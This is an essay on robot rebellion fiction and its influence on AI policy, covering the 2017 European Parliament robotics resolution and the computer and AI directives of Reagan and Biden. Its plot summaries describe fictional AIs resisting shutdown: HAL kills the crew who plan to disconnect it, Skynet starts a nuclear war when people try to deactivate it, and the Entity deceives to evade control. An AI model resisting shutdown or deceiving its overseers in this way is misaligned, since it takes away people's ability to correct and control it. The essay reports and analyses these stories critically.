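# Robot Rebellion Fiction and the Politics of AI Risk and AI Rights

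## Which stories are meant, and what would show that they shaped politics?

Rebellion fiction is about artificial beings that defy or attack the people who made or own them. The theme is older than the computer. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about a revolt of artificial workers was staged in 1921. Film-makers have returned to the theme since, most famously in *The Terminator* (1984). Politicians now cite these stories when they discuss artificial intelligence (AI), and the titles appear in parliamentary debates, official texts and research on public fears.

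It is harder to say whether the stories changed anything. A legislator who mentions *The Terminator* may have started worrying about AI because of the film, or may have worried for years and wanted an example everyone would recognise. Both cases look the same in a transcript, so a claim of influence needs better evidence than a quoted title. It also requires some knowledge of the plots, which are less one-sided than people usually suggest when they cite them.

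### The main works

In Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein gives life to a creature and abandons it in horror. The creature murders Victor's young brother, and an innocent servant is executed for the crime. When Victor meets the creature on a glacier above Chamonix, it demands a hearing and blames its violence on how people have treated it: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend."

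Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920, introduced the word "robot", which Čapek credited to his brother Josef. It comes from *robota*, Czech for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, a factory assembles robots from synthetic flesh, not metal, and sells them around the world as workers and soldiers. Eventually they declare man "an outlaw in the universe" and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

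Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) takes place largely on a spaceship that the computer HAL 9000 controls. Two astronauts suspect that HAL is malfunctioning and discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and the hibernating crew, and shuts the other out of the ship. The surviving astronaut forces his way back in and disconnects HAL by removing its modules one at a time.

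In James Cameron's *The Terminator*, the American defence network Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when people try to deactivate it. Facing defeat by the human survivors, Skynet sends a lifelike android back in time to kill the mother of the future resistance leader (Bangor University, *The Terminator at 40*, 2024). In both this film and *2001*, the machine starts killing when people move to shut it down.

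### Menace and liberation

In a menace story, such as *The Terminator*, the machine is the villain and the audience wants it destroyed. In a liberation story, the machine has been wronged and its revolt is at least partly justified. The standard example is Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), in which a corporation makes replicants, artificial humans who live for four years, to labour on space colonies. A few escape to Earth, where a former policeman is assigned to hunt them down. Their leader, Roy Batty, asks the head of the corporation for a longer life.

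The moral case behind such stories is an old argument about slavery. Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* (2020) compares robot uprisings in fiction with the long history of slave revolts, and includes *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* among its examples. Giving a machine the strength to do heavy work raises no question about how its owner treats it, but giving it mental faculties does. If human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too. A legislature cannot stipulate, as fiction can, that a machine has the kind of mind this argument requires.

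But Dihal's two examples are also menace stories. Batty asks his maker for a longer life and crushes the man's skull when told this is impossible. A little later he saves the man who has been hunting him from a fatal fall. Čapek mixes menace and sympathy even more thoroughly. Helena, the wife of the factory's general manager, hopes to show the world that robots are the equals of people, and she saves the robot Radius from the stamping mill, which grinds up defective robots. "I don't want a master," Radius tells her, as any slave might, but he adds that he wants to be master over people. The humans are not innocent either. Governments have bought robots as soldiers, and robot troops have slaughtered seven hundred thousand citizens, evidently on their commander's orders, before the revolt reaches the island. Universities petition for limits on production, and the shareholders refuse. Even after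 news of the uprising, the managers plan to build robots of different colours and languages and stir up hatred between them so that they never unite again.

So the label depends partly on the work and partly on what an audience takes from it. Čapek was unhappy with how audiences understood his play. After critics, including George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, discussed it in London, he replied that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots", a remark quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The English adaptation staged in New York and London may have made matters worse. It cut most of the final speech, in which the last man alive entrusts the world to two robots who have fallen in love, and so lost much of the hope in Čapek's ending.

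The same plot can produce fear or pity partly because fictional AIs are often human-like. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Wright, 2022) summarises a study in which Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues sorted fictional AIs into four types: rigid automatic machines, human-like beings, helpers that extend a person's abilities, and systems that run facilities in the background. The human-like type was the most common, and writers usually treat it as a metaphor for people. Like a person, a human-like AI can be a murderer or a victim, while software that runs a building fits either role less easily.

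### Some terms

Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, dangers and remedies stand out more than others. The communication scholar Robert Entman, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, writes that a frame can promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In *The Terminator*, the problem is a machine that wants people dead, the cause is the decision to give it control of weapons, the moral judgement is that the machine is evil, and the remedy is to destroy it or never build it. Someone who frames AI through *Blade Runner* sees the problem as servitude, blames the manufacturer, and arrives at a different remedy.

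The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* describes how American defence officials use popular films to explain the stakes of AI in war. It argues that picturing a war of Terminators may hide the duller uses, such as data processing and decision support, through which AI will broadly shape conflict in the near term.

Priming is narrower. It means bringing an idea to mind just before a question, which may change the answer. A pollster who shows people a red-eyed robot and then asks how they feel about AI has primed them. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner follows the scholars Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young in arguing that fictional tropes both frame the conversation and prime the audience to interpret events in a particular way.

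Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend and would reject. It does not require malice or consciousness. Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001* illustrates it fairly well. HAL has a general duty to report information accurately and special orders to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts. It cannot reconcile these instructions, and it reasons that it would no longer have to lie if the crew were dead.

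AI rights are moral or legal protections owed to an AI system for its own sake. They are distinct from legal personhood, which is the ability to hold rights and duties in law. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property and be sued, though nobody thinks they feel pain. Cruelty laws protect animals even though the animals are not legal persons. A lawyer might want legal personhood for robots only so that accident victims can sue them, rather than to protect the robots.

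### Four grades of evidence

The weakest evidence that fiction influenced politics is a mention of a film in a debate about AI. The cryptography expert Matthew Green, whom Drezner quotes, divided the AI safety community into those with possibly addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". This shows that Green expected readers to know the film and connect it with fear of AI, but not that the film gave anyone that fear. Green was using the title to mock the fear, so counting mentions can mislead as a measure of alarm.

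A witness's report is better evidence, because someone with first-hand knowledge says that a story affected what people thought or did. Wright, who works at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, recalls often having to begin talks by moving the definition of AI away from killer robots and Skynet, and thinks that science fiction has shaped how some of the people in question see the technology. This is decent evidence of what those people thought but weaker evidence of where they got the idea, and an educator who spends time correcting a misconception is likely to notice it everywhere. The most useful witness was in the room when a decision changed and wrote it down soon afterwards. General opinions count for much less. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru may well be right when she tells the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that pop culture has "this huge power to shape peoples' thinking", but she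 is not describing a particular event.

Officials sometimes refer to fiction in official texts. The opening recital of the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics (an introductory clause that imposes no obligation) names Frankenstein's monster and Čapek's robot. Such a passage proves that the drafters had the story in mind and that a majority kept the passage, but not that the story changed the policy. A rough test for that is to remove the passage and see whether any of the demands that follow loses its justification. Fiction can also influence a document that names no titles, and a search for film titles would miss this influence. For example, Wright mentions Jennifer Robertson's argument that the Japanese government's vision of an AI future drew on sexist ideas of technology found in some science fiction.

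Survey experiments provide the remaining grade of evidence, an effect measured against a comparison group. In an invented example, a researcher randomly splits 1,000 people into two equal groups. One group watches a scene from *The Terminator*, the other watches a nature film, and everyone then answers the same question about restricting AI. If 60 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second favour restriction, the gap is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been much alike beforehand, so the *Terminator* scene probably caused the gap. But the experiment measures only answers given minutes after a clip. The effect may be gone in a week, and legislators may never hear of it.

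These grades have different strengths, so they do not form a simple ranking. An experiment gives strong evidence of cause but usually studies people with no power over policy, while an official text comes from people who have that power but gives little evidence of cause. The ideal case would be an official with a position on record who is known to have encountered a story and changed position shortly afterwards, with nothing else in between that could account for the change.

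### The rival explanations

That last condition is the hardest to meet because in many cases the speaker already held the view. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter urging a six-month pause in AI development, but Drezner points out that he had first signed a similar letter in 2015. If Musk had quoted a 2022 film in support of the pause, the earlier signature would have shown that his concern predated the film. Older films are harder to rule out as influences. A politician may have seen *The Terminator* at fifteen, decades before saying anything in public about AI, and archives are unlikely to show what effect it had.

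If a survey finds that fans of menace stories are more afraid of AI than other people, that correlation doesn't show that the stories caused the fear, however large the sample. People who already fear AI may choose such stories, or a general distrust of technology may produce both the taste and the fear. Randomly assigning people to watch a film or not solves this problem, and questioning the same people before and after they see a film helps somewhat.

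Concern about AI may instead have come from real events and expert warnings. The pause letter was one of several alarms in the spring of 2023. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers, and Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, warned in the *Financial Times* that the leading companies were racing toward a finish line without understanding what lay beyond it. *The Terminator* was nearly forty years old by then, so it cannot by itself explain why concern rose that spring, whereas new warnings can.

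Fiction might still explain the form the concern took. Drezner's own account relies on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever examples come most easily to mind. There are few historical cases of a new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and ordinary citizens alike borrow from fiction. Hogarth's essay, for example, drew on *Jurassic Park*. On this view, fiction shapes how people picture the danger, but their worry has another source, so fiction would matter much more to how people argue about AI than to whether they do. The two are not fully separate, though, because Marvin Minsky, one of the most influential AI researchers of the time, advised Kubrick on the set of *2001*. Some of what audiences learned about thinking machines from films may have originally come from AI research.

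## What did the European Parliament take from fiction in 2017?

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking for EU legislation on robots. Most of it concerns civil liability, or who pays when a machine injures someone or damages property. In the first recital, members observed that from Frankenstein's monster and Pygmalion to the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot, "people have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines". They later cited Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, advised designers to fit kill switches, and raised the possibility of some robots becoming "electronic persons".

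Several members complained that the text drew too heavily on science fiction, and a group of experts repeated the complaint to the European Commission a year later. Parliament published the first draft, the proposed amendments and the debate, so readers can check the complaint against them.

The resolution had limited force. Normally only the Commission can propose EU laws, so Parliament used its right to ask for a proposal. The Commission could refuse, as EU Reporter noted in *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), but it had to give reasons.

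### From draft to vote

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft for the Legal Affairs Committee in May 2016 as rapporteur, the member who steers a text through Parliament. Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, wanted strict liability as the rule, so that a victim would have to prove only that there was damage and that the robot caused it. She also wanted companies to disclose how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of people, and invited governments to consider a general basic income.

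In one recital, Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that an unprepared humanity might lose control of its creation and perhaps its ability "to ensure the survival of the species". This resembles the plot of a menace story, but by 2016 some famous scientists were also giving such warnings. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a list of 132 changes that members proposed that October, includes a new recital on the dangers of robotics by the Greek member Notis Marias, who cited Stephen Hawking as his authority.

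The committee showed little support for the recital's wording about the survival of the species. Delvaux herself proposed replacing "a few decades" with a long-term perspective. The German member Axel Voss wanted to end the recital after the claim that AI might surpass people, and three liberals wanted to delete it entirely. The adopted version keeps only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. Strict liability became one of two approaches for the Commission to evaluate, and the full Parliament rejected the basic income proposal. After the vote, Delvaux tweeted that she was disappointed by "the coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*.

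Parliament's own pages give different results for the vote. The legislative record, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions (609 in total). The European Parliament's French press release gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions (604 in total), and Agence Europe printed the same figures. Members also vote separately on amendments and on parts of a text, so one of the counts may belong to a different vote. The press release is probably more reliable, although news reports that match it may have copied it. On either count, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one.

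### The literary opening

The recital on Frankenstein and the others went from the draft into the final text unchanged, although several members tried to amend it. Eleftherios Synadinos, another Greek member, proposed deleting it, as did the liberals Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg. The Bulgarian member Angel Dzhambazki wanted to keep it but add that people had "feared" intelligent machines as well as fantasised about them.

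Dzhambazki had a point, since *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* are about artificial beings that kill, and in some versions of the legend the Golem runs out of control too. Only the story of Pygmalion, a sculptor whose statue comes to life and marries him, is gentle. But the recital mentions the dream of building such beings and not their revolts, so it is hard to read as a warning.

Each of Parliament's later demands would keep its justification without the recital on fiction. The next recital introduces a new subject, a coming industrial revolution, and the one on the market cites average growth in robot sales of 17 per cent a year between 2010 and 2014. Parliament's definition of a smart robot also takes nothing from Čapek. One of its conditions is "absence of life in the biological sense", which would arguably exclude his robots because they are made of synthetic flesh.

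The full Parliament debated the text the day before the vote. In the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), the Polish edition of the transcript, three Czech members mention that Čapek gave the world the word "robot", but they draw different conclusions. Jiří Maštálka, from the left, said that Čapek had foreseen the problems robots would bring, then talked about Czech workers losing their jobs. Pavel Svoboda, from the centre-right, supported the report but not a special legal status for robots. The liberal Dita Charanzová felt honoured as a Czech, but thought it wrong to mix science fiction with a real need to settle liability.

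Kallas objected to fiction more generally. She said that books and films are good for starting emotional discussions but a bad basis for decisions, and that people who think about robots "in terms of Star Wars and Terminator" get it wrong. Even Delvaux, whose draft had introduced Frankenstein's monster, began her speech by insisting that robots and AI were not science fiction. She pointed out that all sorts of robots were already on the market.

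### Asimov's Laws

Asimov, an American science fiction writer, set out three laws for robots in his story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov later added a "zeroth" law that forbids harm to humanity as a whole. Parliament printed all four in a footnote. (The draft called the story "Runabout". The final text corrected the title but dates the story to 1943.)

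Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, and the laws let him write about robots with safeguards. Safeguards that always worked would have made dull stories, so he wrote about the laws conflicting or producing results nobody wanted. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The order is weak, and the robot's makers have strengthened its Third Law, self-preservation, because it was so expensive. The robot ends up running in circles at the distance from the pool where the order and the danger balance. One of the men breaks the deadlock by risking his own life, which triggers the First Law.

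An engineer could not build a robot from these laws. Suppose a driverless ambulance is carrying a patient. Driving fast endangers pedestrians and driving slowly endangers the patient, so both choices conflict with the First Law, which gives no way to weigh one risk against the other. The Second Law would have the ambulance obey a thief who told it to pull over and open its doors, as long as nobody got hurt. Someone would have to define "harm", decide whose orders count and set an acceptable level of risk, and the three laws would help very little with those decisions.

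Parliament's recital treats Asimov's laws as directed at designers, producers and operators, because the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". Telling a manufacturer that its robots must not hurt people is ordinary product safety. Delvaux's draft was closer to Asimov. It directed the laws at people only until robots "become or are made self-aware", if they ever did, which left open the possibility that the laws might one day apply to the robots themselves. This condition, which the final text left out, is the clearest case of a premise from fiction affecting what the draft said.

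An amendment by Therese Comodini Cachia of Malta and Michał Boni of Poland would have come close to turning a rule from a short story into a requirement. It dropped the clause about self-awareness but said that the process of giving robots autonomy and the ability to learn "should be subjected to Asimov's laws". The final recital mentions autonomous and self-learning robots but leaves out the reference to Asimov's laws.

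The annex contains a voluntary code for robotics engineers, which includes a principle that robots should not harm a human. Parliament put this principle under "non-maleficence", next to beneficence, autonomy and justice, the other three standard principles of medical ethics. The code would therefore read the same without Asimov, although the principle resembles his First Law.

The reference to Asimov's laws still misled people. In January, Euronews (2017) listed the three laws among the "general principles proposed". The mistake was easy to make because the recital that mentions Asimov appears under the heading "General principles". In the plenary debate, the German conservative Arne Gericke compared the report to a cheap pulp novel and accused Delvaux of copying her rules of conduct for robots from science fiction, although her code was for engineers.

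### Electronic persons

Gericke thought the proposal on legal personality was much worse. It was meant to solve a liability problem. Under the product liability rules of the time, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two. Suppose a delivery robot has been learning its own routes for two years and knocks down a cyclist. If the manufacturer shows that the robot had no defect when it left the factory, and the owner shows that she followed the manual, the cyclist may be unable to get compensation from either of them.

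Parliament asked the Commission to study six possible measures. They included compulsory insurance, like that for cars, and a compensation fund for damage that the insurance did not cover. A public register would link each robot to its fund, and manufacturers or owners who paid in might get limited liability. The last option, only "in the long run", was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The robot would then be a legal person, as a company is, and anyone it injured could claim against it without finding a human at fault. In the European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017), the Dutch edition of the record, Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian Socialist, explained his vote by saying that the status would help to compensate victims when nobody could fully attribute responsibility to a human.

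None of this amounts to AI rights, because the adopted text gives an electronic person a duty to pay damages but no protection for its own sake. Delvaux's draft came closer, with its reference to "specific rights and obligations" and a fund that could handle investments, donations and payments to robots for their services "in the interests of the robot". But even these rights look financial, since a robot that has to pay damages must be able to hold money. Neither version protects a robot from suffering or deletion, and both include advice that designers install kill switches, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of protecting robots.

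Some opponents nevertheless took the proposal as a claim about the moral standing of robots. Branislav Škripek, a Slovak conservative, said that human rights belong to humans and that ascribing them to AI goes against the order of creation. "Robots are not humans," Charanzová told the chamber, "it is pure science fiction to think otherwise." Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Socialist, replied to Gericke that many kinds of company have legal personality too, and that the report clearly treats robots as machines. She was right about the law, but she didn't show that legal personality would be useful for robots.

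Gilles Lebreton, a far-right French member, raised a stronger, practical objection, that electronic personality would free manufacturers and users from responsibility. If a manufacturer owes only a fixed contribution to the robot's fund, it has less reason to spend money on safety, and a victim whose losses exceed the fund may not be fully compensated. Compulsory insurance could pay the same victim without making the robot a legal person.

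By the time of the vote, the text had moved towards human responsibility. Under Delvaux's draft, the more autonomous a robot was, the lower other parties' responsibility should be. In the adopted version, more autonomy means greater responsibility for whoever trained the robot, and for now responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". The resolution's most controversial clause was only a request to study the option of electronic personhood. The annex, which sets out what the requested law should contain, recommends insurance and a fund and does not mention electronic persons.

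### The experts' letter

The clause still alarmed experts. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter to the European Commission in March 2018, when it was preparing its first strategy on AI and robotics. According to RENFORCE Blog (2018), the letter's main request was not to create an electronic legal person. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans explained that the strategy might include legal personality for autonomous robots and that she had modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk. By then she had more than 100 signatories. Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 on 13 April, and UP' Magazine reports 220.

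The signatories called electronic personality "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They argued that a robot, unlike a company, would have no people behind it to represent and direct it, and that giving robots legal personality could breach human rights law. They also accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how far they can teach themselves (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*). They said its perception of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements".

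The letter shows what many specialists thought of the resolution, but it is weaker evidence of where Parliament got its ideas, because the signatories were judging the text from outside. They could point to its references to Frankenstein and Asimov, but the case for electronic persons rests on the gap in liability law and can be made without either.

Their complaint is more convincing about the robots Parliament had in mind. The resolution describes machines that learn from experience and interact with their surroundings "in a unique and unforeseeable manner". If members overestimated the robots of 2017, films may have contributed, but so may newspapers and the robot industry's own publicity, and the drafts do not show which of these influenced them. The drafts do show that members removed the passages closest to fiction, on self-aware robots and human survival, and that the remaining proposals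 do not depend on the literary references.

The references to fiction had a clearer effect on the argument, because they gave opponents a way to make the whole report sound unserious. But they probably changed few minds. Kallas told the chamber that strict liability and electronic personality would shift too much responsibility away from the people who use robots, and that Europe needed to encourage innovation. She had already proposed amendments along those lines in October 2016, and would have had reason to oppose both ideas even if Delvaux had not opened with fiction.

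### What reached the law

The European Commission was polite and noncommittal from the start. It welcomed the initiative as timely in *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), a speech on the committee's report. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, did not mention electronic persons when he answered for the Commission in the February debate. He listed laws that already applied to robots, said the Commission was evaluating the product liability directive, and asked for wider consultation before any decision on legislation.

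The Commission did not propose them either in the AI strategy it published in April 2018. It had shown no interest in the idea a year earlier, so the open letter, which had been circulating for weeks, was probably not the reason. The Commission's advisers in the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies also seem to have been wary of the underlying idea that machines are autonomous. The title of the statement they completed in March 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, puts "autonomous" in quotation marks.

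In 2019 an expert group on liability advised the Commission that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they cause to existing people and organisations. Parliament took the same position in an October 2020 resolution, for which Axel Voss was rapporteur. The EU then dealt with much of the original problem through its 2024 product liability directive, which covers software and requires courts assessing whether a product is defective to consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The cyclist in the earlier example would have a better claim against the manufacturer, even though the robot is not a legal person.

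The AI Act, also adopted in 2024, places its duties on the people and organisations that develop, supply and use AI systems. It does not create electronic persons or mention Asimov. Some American states have prohibited AI personhood, but European legislators did not have to because the Commission never proposed it.

The kill switch has the closest counterpart in the AI Act. Parliament's annex asked designers for "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that were consistent with reasonable design objectives, and Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* describes them as a way to turn robots off in emergencies. Under the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control. Such devices are standard in industrial machinery, and EU rules required emergency stops on many machines long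 before 2017, though the name "kill switch" sounds dramatic and American legislators have since put it in the title of a bill. Neither the annex's advice nor the Act's rule on stop buttons mentions a machine that resists being switched off, as HAL does in *2001*.

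## Has a film ever moved an American president to act?

An American president can order a study or sign a directive without a vote, so a film that impresses a president is more likely to influence policy than one that impresses a member of the European Parliament, which acts through committees and majority votes. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed a directive on computer security fifteen months later. Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* in 2023, the year he signed an executive order on AI. The evidence that a film influenced policy is much stronger for Reagan, although his directive had little to do with the machine in *WarGames*.

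### *WarGames* at Camp David

*WarGames* is a story about misalignment. A teenager called David Lightman has his computer dial a series of phone numbers, hoping to find a games company. He reaches a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The NORAD computer keeps playing after he disconnects, and tries to launch real missiles to win.

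Lawrence Lasker, one of the two screenwriters of *WarGames*, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls arranging the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. The Reagan Library's list of films the couple watched confirms that they saw it at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

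What Reagan did next is less certain. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) describes a White House meeting the following Wednesday about arms talks with the Soviet Union. Reagan put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and told the group the plot in detail while some of the legislators suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"

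The meeting certainly took place. In the Reagan Library's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983), White House staff list Vessey as a participant and record that sixteen members of Congress came, the same number Kaplan gives. But the papers don't record the conversation, so readers depend on Kaplan, who wrote more than thirty years later from interviews and library documents. In its review *Dark Territory*, the Washington Independent Review of Books notes that his book on the subject keeps many interviewees anonymous. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who watched the film with the Reagans, also says that the president later raised it with a group of congressmen. Reagan therefore very probably talked about the film that week, though his exact words are less certain.

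Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think." According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, the question had gone to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham already knew that the NSA was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and reasoned that those countries could eventually do the same to the United States.

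Latham was also a friend of Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and move around in it. Ware had advised the film's writers too. When they doubted that an outsider could telephone a NORAD computer, he told them that officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. The president therefore received much the same warning twice, first in a film that Ware had helped make plausible and then from an official who already knew Ware's views.

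### From a question to a directive

On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). Kaplan writes that the question to Vessey set off the memos and studies that led to it. This is the most important link in the story, but the documents only partly support it.

One of them is the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a draft with a routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The CIA official who filled in the routing sheet noted that the draft now covered "Automated Information Systems", meaning computers, and that this significantly changed the policy's scope.

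The film probably had its effect, if it had any, on a policy on telecommunications. Within three months of the president's question about computers, his staff were adding computers to that policy. But neither the draft nor the routing sheet mentions the film or the question, and officials had other reasons to make the change. The Defense Department had set up a computer security centre inside the NSA in 1981. In the summer of 1983, the press reported that the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, had broken into computers around the country, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. We can't separate the film's effect from that of the 414s using these papers.

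The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government computer systems. Reagan also ordered that suitable work begun under the 1977 directive continue. The 1984 directive offered companies encouragement, advice and some help, although Kaplan says it put the NSA in charge of business and personal computers as well. It alarmed Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, who did not want an intelligence agency involved in civilian life. Congress passed his bill as the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for setting standards for most civilian government computers.

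NSDD-145 names foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals as threats, all of them people trying to get into a computer from outside. Much of the danger in *WarGames*, however, comes from the computer itself. The critic Roger Ebert, quoted in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, wrote that computers "will follow their programs to illogical conclusions". Even perfect security against hackers would not have stopped the machine from trying to win if a NORAD officer had started the same game from inside the building.

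Lasker says the film's message was to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. He recalls that General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, loved this message and complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the process to save time. The directive's policies do not address that complaint.

The wording of the question may explain why the subject changed from a computer malfunction to a break-in. Weinberg remembers Nancy Reagan asking "Could that really happen?" when the film ended, and he took her to mean a malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear disaster. Kaplan takes the president's similar question to mean a break-in. The president's phrase "something like this" could cover either, but the question went to Latham, an expert on intercepting communications, and he answered the part about intruders.

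### The hearings and the hacking law

Congress was also working on computer crime. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, says that committees screened clips from *WarGames* at important hearings and that the film was "a critical part of the dialogue" on the first federal anti-hacking law, passed in 1984. His account is second-hand, but the film clearly reached the legislators. The pop-culture site Throwbacks says members of Congress called the film "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing", a phrase from the House report on the bill. That praise is for Lightman's method of finding computers by telephone and provides no evidence about a machine that starts wars.

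*WarGames* cannot have given Congress the idea for a computer-crime law. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on such a bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened. Members of the House introduced six such bills in 1983, according to *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos. The film may have helped one of them pass.

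Neal Patrick, a seventeen-year-old member of the 414s, testified to the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials on 26 September 1983. He was a fan of *WarGames*, according to BRG's *Nervous System*, so the press saw him as almost a real-life version of Lightman, the film's hero. Ware testified the following month. The subcommittee concluded in its report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), that the media concentrated on hackers but the greatest threat came from staff with authorised access.

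### Biden and *Dead Reckoning*

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make leading developers share safety test results with the government. He also directed federal agencies to write standards for testing AI systems and guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, that Biden had relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching the film *Dead Reckoning*. Its villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with Biden, said that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

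Reed was a first-hand witness speaking soon afterwards, so his account is good evidence for what it covers. But his remark sounds at least half joking, and it implies that Biden was already worried. Reed did not say that the film led Biden to question officials, change the order or sign it sooner.

He also said Biden had been alarmed by seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and by hearing software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien write that such fakes led Biden to make labelling a priority. His Cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. In June, weeks before *Dead Reckoning* opened on 12 July, he met civil society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. The order also built on safety commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies that summer.

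Part of the order does resemble the film. Its definition of the most powerful models includes those that could help a system evade human control through deception, as the Entity does. But the open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development had already warned about losing control, and many of Biden's advisers could have told him about it. The Entity also imitates a human voice, but at the signing Biden talked about a fake recording of his own voice. "When the hell did I say that?" he remembered asking, in a speech quoted in *Biden’s AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission* (Kilander, 2023).

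The headlines went further than Reed had. *Fortune* carried the Associated Press report on 30 October under a headline that did not mention the film. Two days later it published Hagy and Jones (2023), *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, whose full headline identified the factor as the latest Tom Cruise film. Hagy and Jones acknowledge that the order was months in the making and that nobody had said when Biden watched the film. *The Independent* had better grounds for its headline, that the film had "fuelled" Biden's concerns, because Reed did say it gave him more to worry about. But that added worry does not show that the film led to the order, which was already in preparation.

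The order lasted less than fifteen months. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, on the grounds that it held back innovation, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered a review of the measures that agencies had taken under it.

### What the films added

Reagan learned more from *WarGames* than Biden did from *Dead Reckoning*. Ware had been warning about networks for sixteen years, but his concerns had not reached the president. The film turned them into a story that Reagan could retell to a room full of legislators, and it prompted a question he could ask the one officer who could order an answer. Biden had been questioning scientists and technology executives for months by the time he saw the Entity sink a submarine in *Dead Reckoning*, so he already knew whom to ask.

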